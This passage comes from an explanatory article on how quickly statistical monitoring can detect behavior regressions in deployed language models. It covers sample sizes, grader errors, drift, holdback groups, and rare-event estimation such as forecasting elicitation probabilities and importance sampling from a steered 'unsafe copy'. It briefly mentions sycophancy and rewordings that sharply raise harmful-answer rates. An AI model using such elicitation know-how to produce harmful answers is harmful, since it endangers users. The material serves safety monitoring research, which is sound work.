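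Correcting for many metrics increases the required sample size more for an ordinary 5% test than for a stricter one, because the 5% test starts with a lower threshold. Dividing the 5% among 1,000 metrics raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. For 80% power, the 7.84 in the sample-size formula becomes (4.06 + 0.84)², or 24.0, so the test needs about three times as many graded turns.

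The extra metrics cost almost nothing if a program can compute them, as it can for word counts, message lengths and refusals that use a standard phrase. If each metric needs its own call to a language model, 1,000 metrics would cost $0.30 per turn even with Luna, and the $470 test would cost $470,000. A company could reduce this cost by having the grader answer many questions in one call, if the answers stay accurate.

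### Rates that wander from week to week

A larger sample doesn't help when the rate changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Chance and changes to system prompts may explain some of the variation that Williams and colleagues found within single deployments, but some variation is inevitable as users change. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

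Assume that a behavior's true weekly rate wanders with a standard deviation of 10%. The difference between one week and another then has a standard deviation of √2 × 10%, or about 14%. A test with 80% power needs a change 2.8 times that large, which is 0.396 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of:

e^0.396 = 1.49

A comparison of the week before an update with the week after therefore can't reliably detect a rise of less than about 1.5-fold. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of graded turns, so grading every turn the company serves would not lower the limit. The rises from 5% to 5.5% and from 10 to 11 per 100,000 are only 1.1-fold, and the rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 is at the limit.

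Averaging four weeks on each side of the comparison would lower the smallest detectable change to about 1.2-fold if weekly fluctuations were independent. They are not fully independent, because trends such as users' growing experience continue from one week to the next. Averaging would also delay the result by three weeks.

Watching more metrics raises the smallest detectable change, from 1.5-fold to twofold with 1,000 metrics and the stricter threshold. Even the twofold figure assumes that background variation in the rates follows a normal distribution, and a news event or holiday could move a rate much further than that distribution predicts.

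A holdback group removes most of this problem, but it cancels only the movement that both versions share. If users start sending more images and the new version handles images differently, the gap between the versions will move too. If that gap moved by 1% a week, the smallest detectable rise would be about 3% for one metric and 5% for 1,000 metrics, low enough to detect all three changes in the table.

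### The combined effect

The next table adds three complications to the ideal case. The grader has a sensitivity of 90%, which multiplies the required sample by 1.1, and a perfect checker removes its false flags. The company grades five turns per user, and the correlation of 0.05 between a user's turns multiplies the sample by 1.2. Watching 1,000 metrics multiplies it by 3.1. A holdback group is assumed to cancel the wandering.

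| Change | Graded turns, ideal case | Graded turns, all three complications | Days at 100,000 a day | Days at 1 million a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% to 5.5% | 62,400 | 256,000 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 to 15 per 100,000 | 1.57 million | 6.4 million | 64 | 6.4 |
| 10 to 11 per 100,000 | 32.9 million | 134 million | 1,340 | 134 |

Most of the increase comes from tracking many metrics. A company can avoid the 1.2 by grading one turn per user. It can also use a lenient threshold for the few behaviors it fears most and a strict one for the rest.

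These figures assume one test with a planned end. Checking continuously doesn't have to take longer when the threshold is already this strict. In the betting approach, a bettor watching one of 1,000 metrics has to reach $20,000 instead of $20. If the rate rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000, a bettor who guessed the size of the rise correctly would reach $20,000 after about 3.9 million graded turns on average, assuming a perfect grader and one turn per user. The fixed test would need 4.8 million. A bettor who has to spread the money over many possible sizes would take longer.

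If a regression affects only a tenth of the traffic, the rest dilutes it. Detecting it then takes roughly 100 times as many turns as if it affected all traffic, unless the company examines that tenth separately.

### Goblins on the same budget

The 175% rise in "goblin" that OpenAI found after the launch of GPT-5.1 would be easy to detect within this sampling budget. At the baseline assumed earlier, one mention in 10,000 responses, detecting it would require 96,000 responses per group. Collecting both groups would take about two days at 100,000 responses a day, or less than five hours at 1 million a day.

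OpenAI could have detected the rise in "goblin" without a holdback group. A 175% rise is a 2.75-fold increase, well above the 1.5-fold detection limit for a comparison of two weeks. Checking 50,000 words at once would have raised the limit to about 2.25-fold, and the increase would still have been detectable.

Use of "gremlin" rose by 52%, which was barely enough for a researcher who already suspected that word to detect, and too little for a search through 50,000 words. At the same assumed baseline, detecting the increase would also have required about 730,000 responses per group.

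Roughly four months passed between OpenAI's first count and its retirement of the Nerdy personality. Counting could have taken hours or days of that time. The rest went to deciding whether the habit mattered, waiting until it got worse, and finding the cause. OpenAI says the investigation led to new tools for auditing a model's behavior, which might shorten the search for a cause next time.

### Behaviors too rare to sample

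Some failures would be serious even at one in 10 million conversations. If the 31 billion weekly turns estimated earlier come from conversations averaging five turns each, such a failure would occur about 620 times a week.

Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 30 million conversations, and detecting a rise from one to two failures in 10 million would require about 235 million per group. A grader with a specificity of 99.9% would also produce about 10,000 false flags for each real failure.

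The alternative is to measure risk more finely than one answer per prompt allows. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply once in every 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and use it to predict failures that a small test never produced. Their method works as follows:

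1. Draw a few hundred or a thousand prompts from the same source as the prompts expected after release.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

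The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (1 in 10⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will produce the behavior about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

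Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

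A company can use forecasts like these to learn that a failure is likely to appear at scale, but a tenfold error would hide any ordinary regression. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. The researchers made predictions for sets at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a billion prompts is a million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test. They assumed that people would ask the same kinds of questions after release as before, which someone deliberately looking for weaknesses would not do.

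Most of the experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general, because estimating the real probability by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made that step cheaper with importance sampling. They create an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, then collect answers from the copy and correct for having used it:

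estimate = average of [1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0] × (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe copy)

Suppose the unsafe copy gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the real model. Of 500 answers from the copy, 250 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the real model would probably have contained no harmful ones. In practice the weights vary from answer to answer, and a few very large ones make the estimate unreliable, so the researchers search for a copy that is unsafe but otherwise close to the original.

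On five small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The checks used 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers per prompt, enough to confirm a probability of one in 1,000 but not one in a billion. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and the experiments don't show whether those are right.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's probability from about one in 8 million to 28%. Even a precise estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to a model's behavior in deployment. They also estimated sycophancy, but only on 20 questions written to invite it, because ordinary prompts produced it too rarely to check the estimates.

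Research on this problem is moving quickly, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as in its infancy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that spends more of its samples on half-written answers that seem to be heading toward the rare behavior, and needs no unsafe copy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) keeps the unsafe copy but tries to make every kind of bad answer more likely by a similar factor, which keeps the ratios stable.

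These methods help most in detecting a regression when the risk is concentrated in a few kinds of conversation. Suppose the model fails only on one kind of request, which appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, and fails in 1% of its replies to it. The overall failure rate is one in 10 million. If an update raises the 1% to 1.5%, a uniform sample would need 784 million conversations per group to detect the change. With a collection of such requests, about 7,700 independent answers from each version would be enough, even without importance sampling.

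The requests are hard to find, since a million random conversations would contain only about ten. A screener could search for them, but the new version might fail on different requests, or on tasks the old version could not attempt. Williams and colleagues also warn that the old conversations they replay may never trigger a danger created by a new ability.

### The fastest method for each kind of regression

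The times below use the ideal case unless the table states otherwise.

| Kind of regression | Fastest method | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Common behavior, small rise everywhere (5% to 5.5%) | Sequential test against a holdback group; about a day at 100,000 graded turns a day | Someone must have chosen to grade the behavior |
| Rare behavior, 50% rise (10 to 15 per 100,000) | The same, with a cheap grader and a second check of every flag; about 17 days at 100,000 a day | False flags and the number of graded turns |
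| Rare behavior, 10% rise (10 to 11 per 100,000) | The same; 33 days at 1 million a day | At least 820,000 users per group if r is 0.05 |
| Fault on some servers | Comparison between servers at the same time; about 110 graded turns per server group for a rise from 5% to 25% | A record of which server produced each turn |
| Fault that affects the old and new versions equally | Fixed questions every day, plus a control chart of live traffic | Too few questions; weekly wandering hides live changes below about 1.5-fold |
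| Sharp rise in an odd word | Automatic counts of every word, before and after an update | Deciding which alerts matter |
| Slow change over months | Holdback group kept for months | The cost of running the old version and withholding improvements |
| Change only in traffic that the company can't sample | Fixed questions that imitate that traffic | How closely the questions resemble real use |
| Behavior that nobody has named | User complaints and learned monitors | The change must be large, concentrated or strange |
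| Failure in one of 10 million conversations | Repeated answers to selected risky prompts, with importance sampling | Finding the prompts that trigger it |
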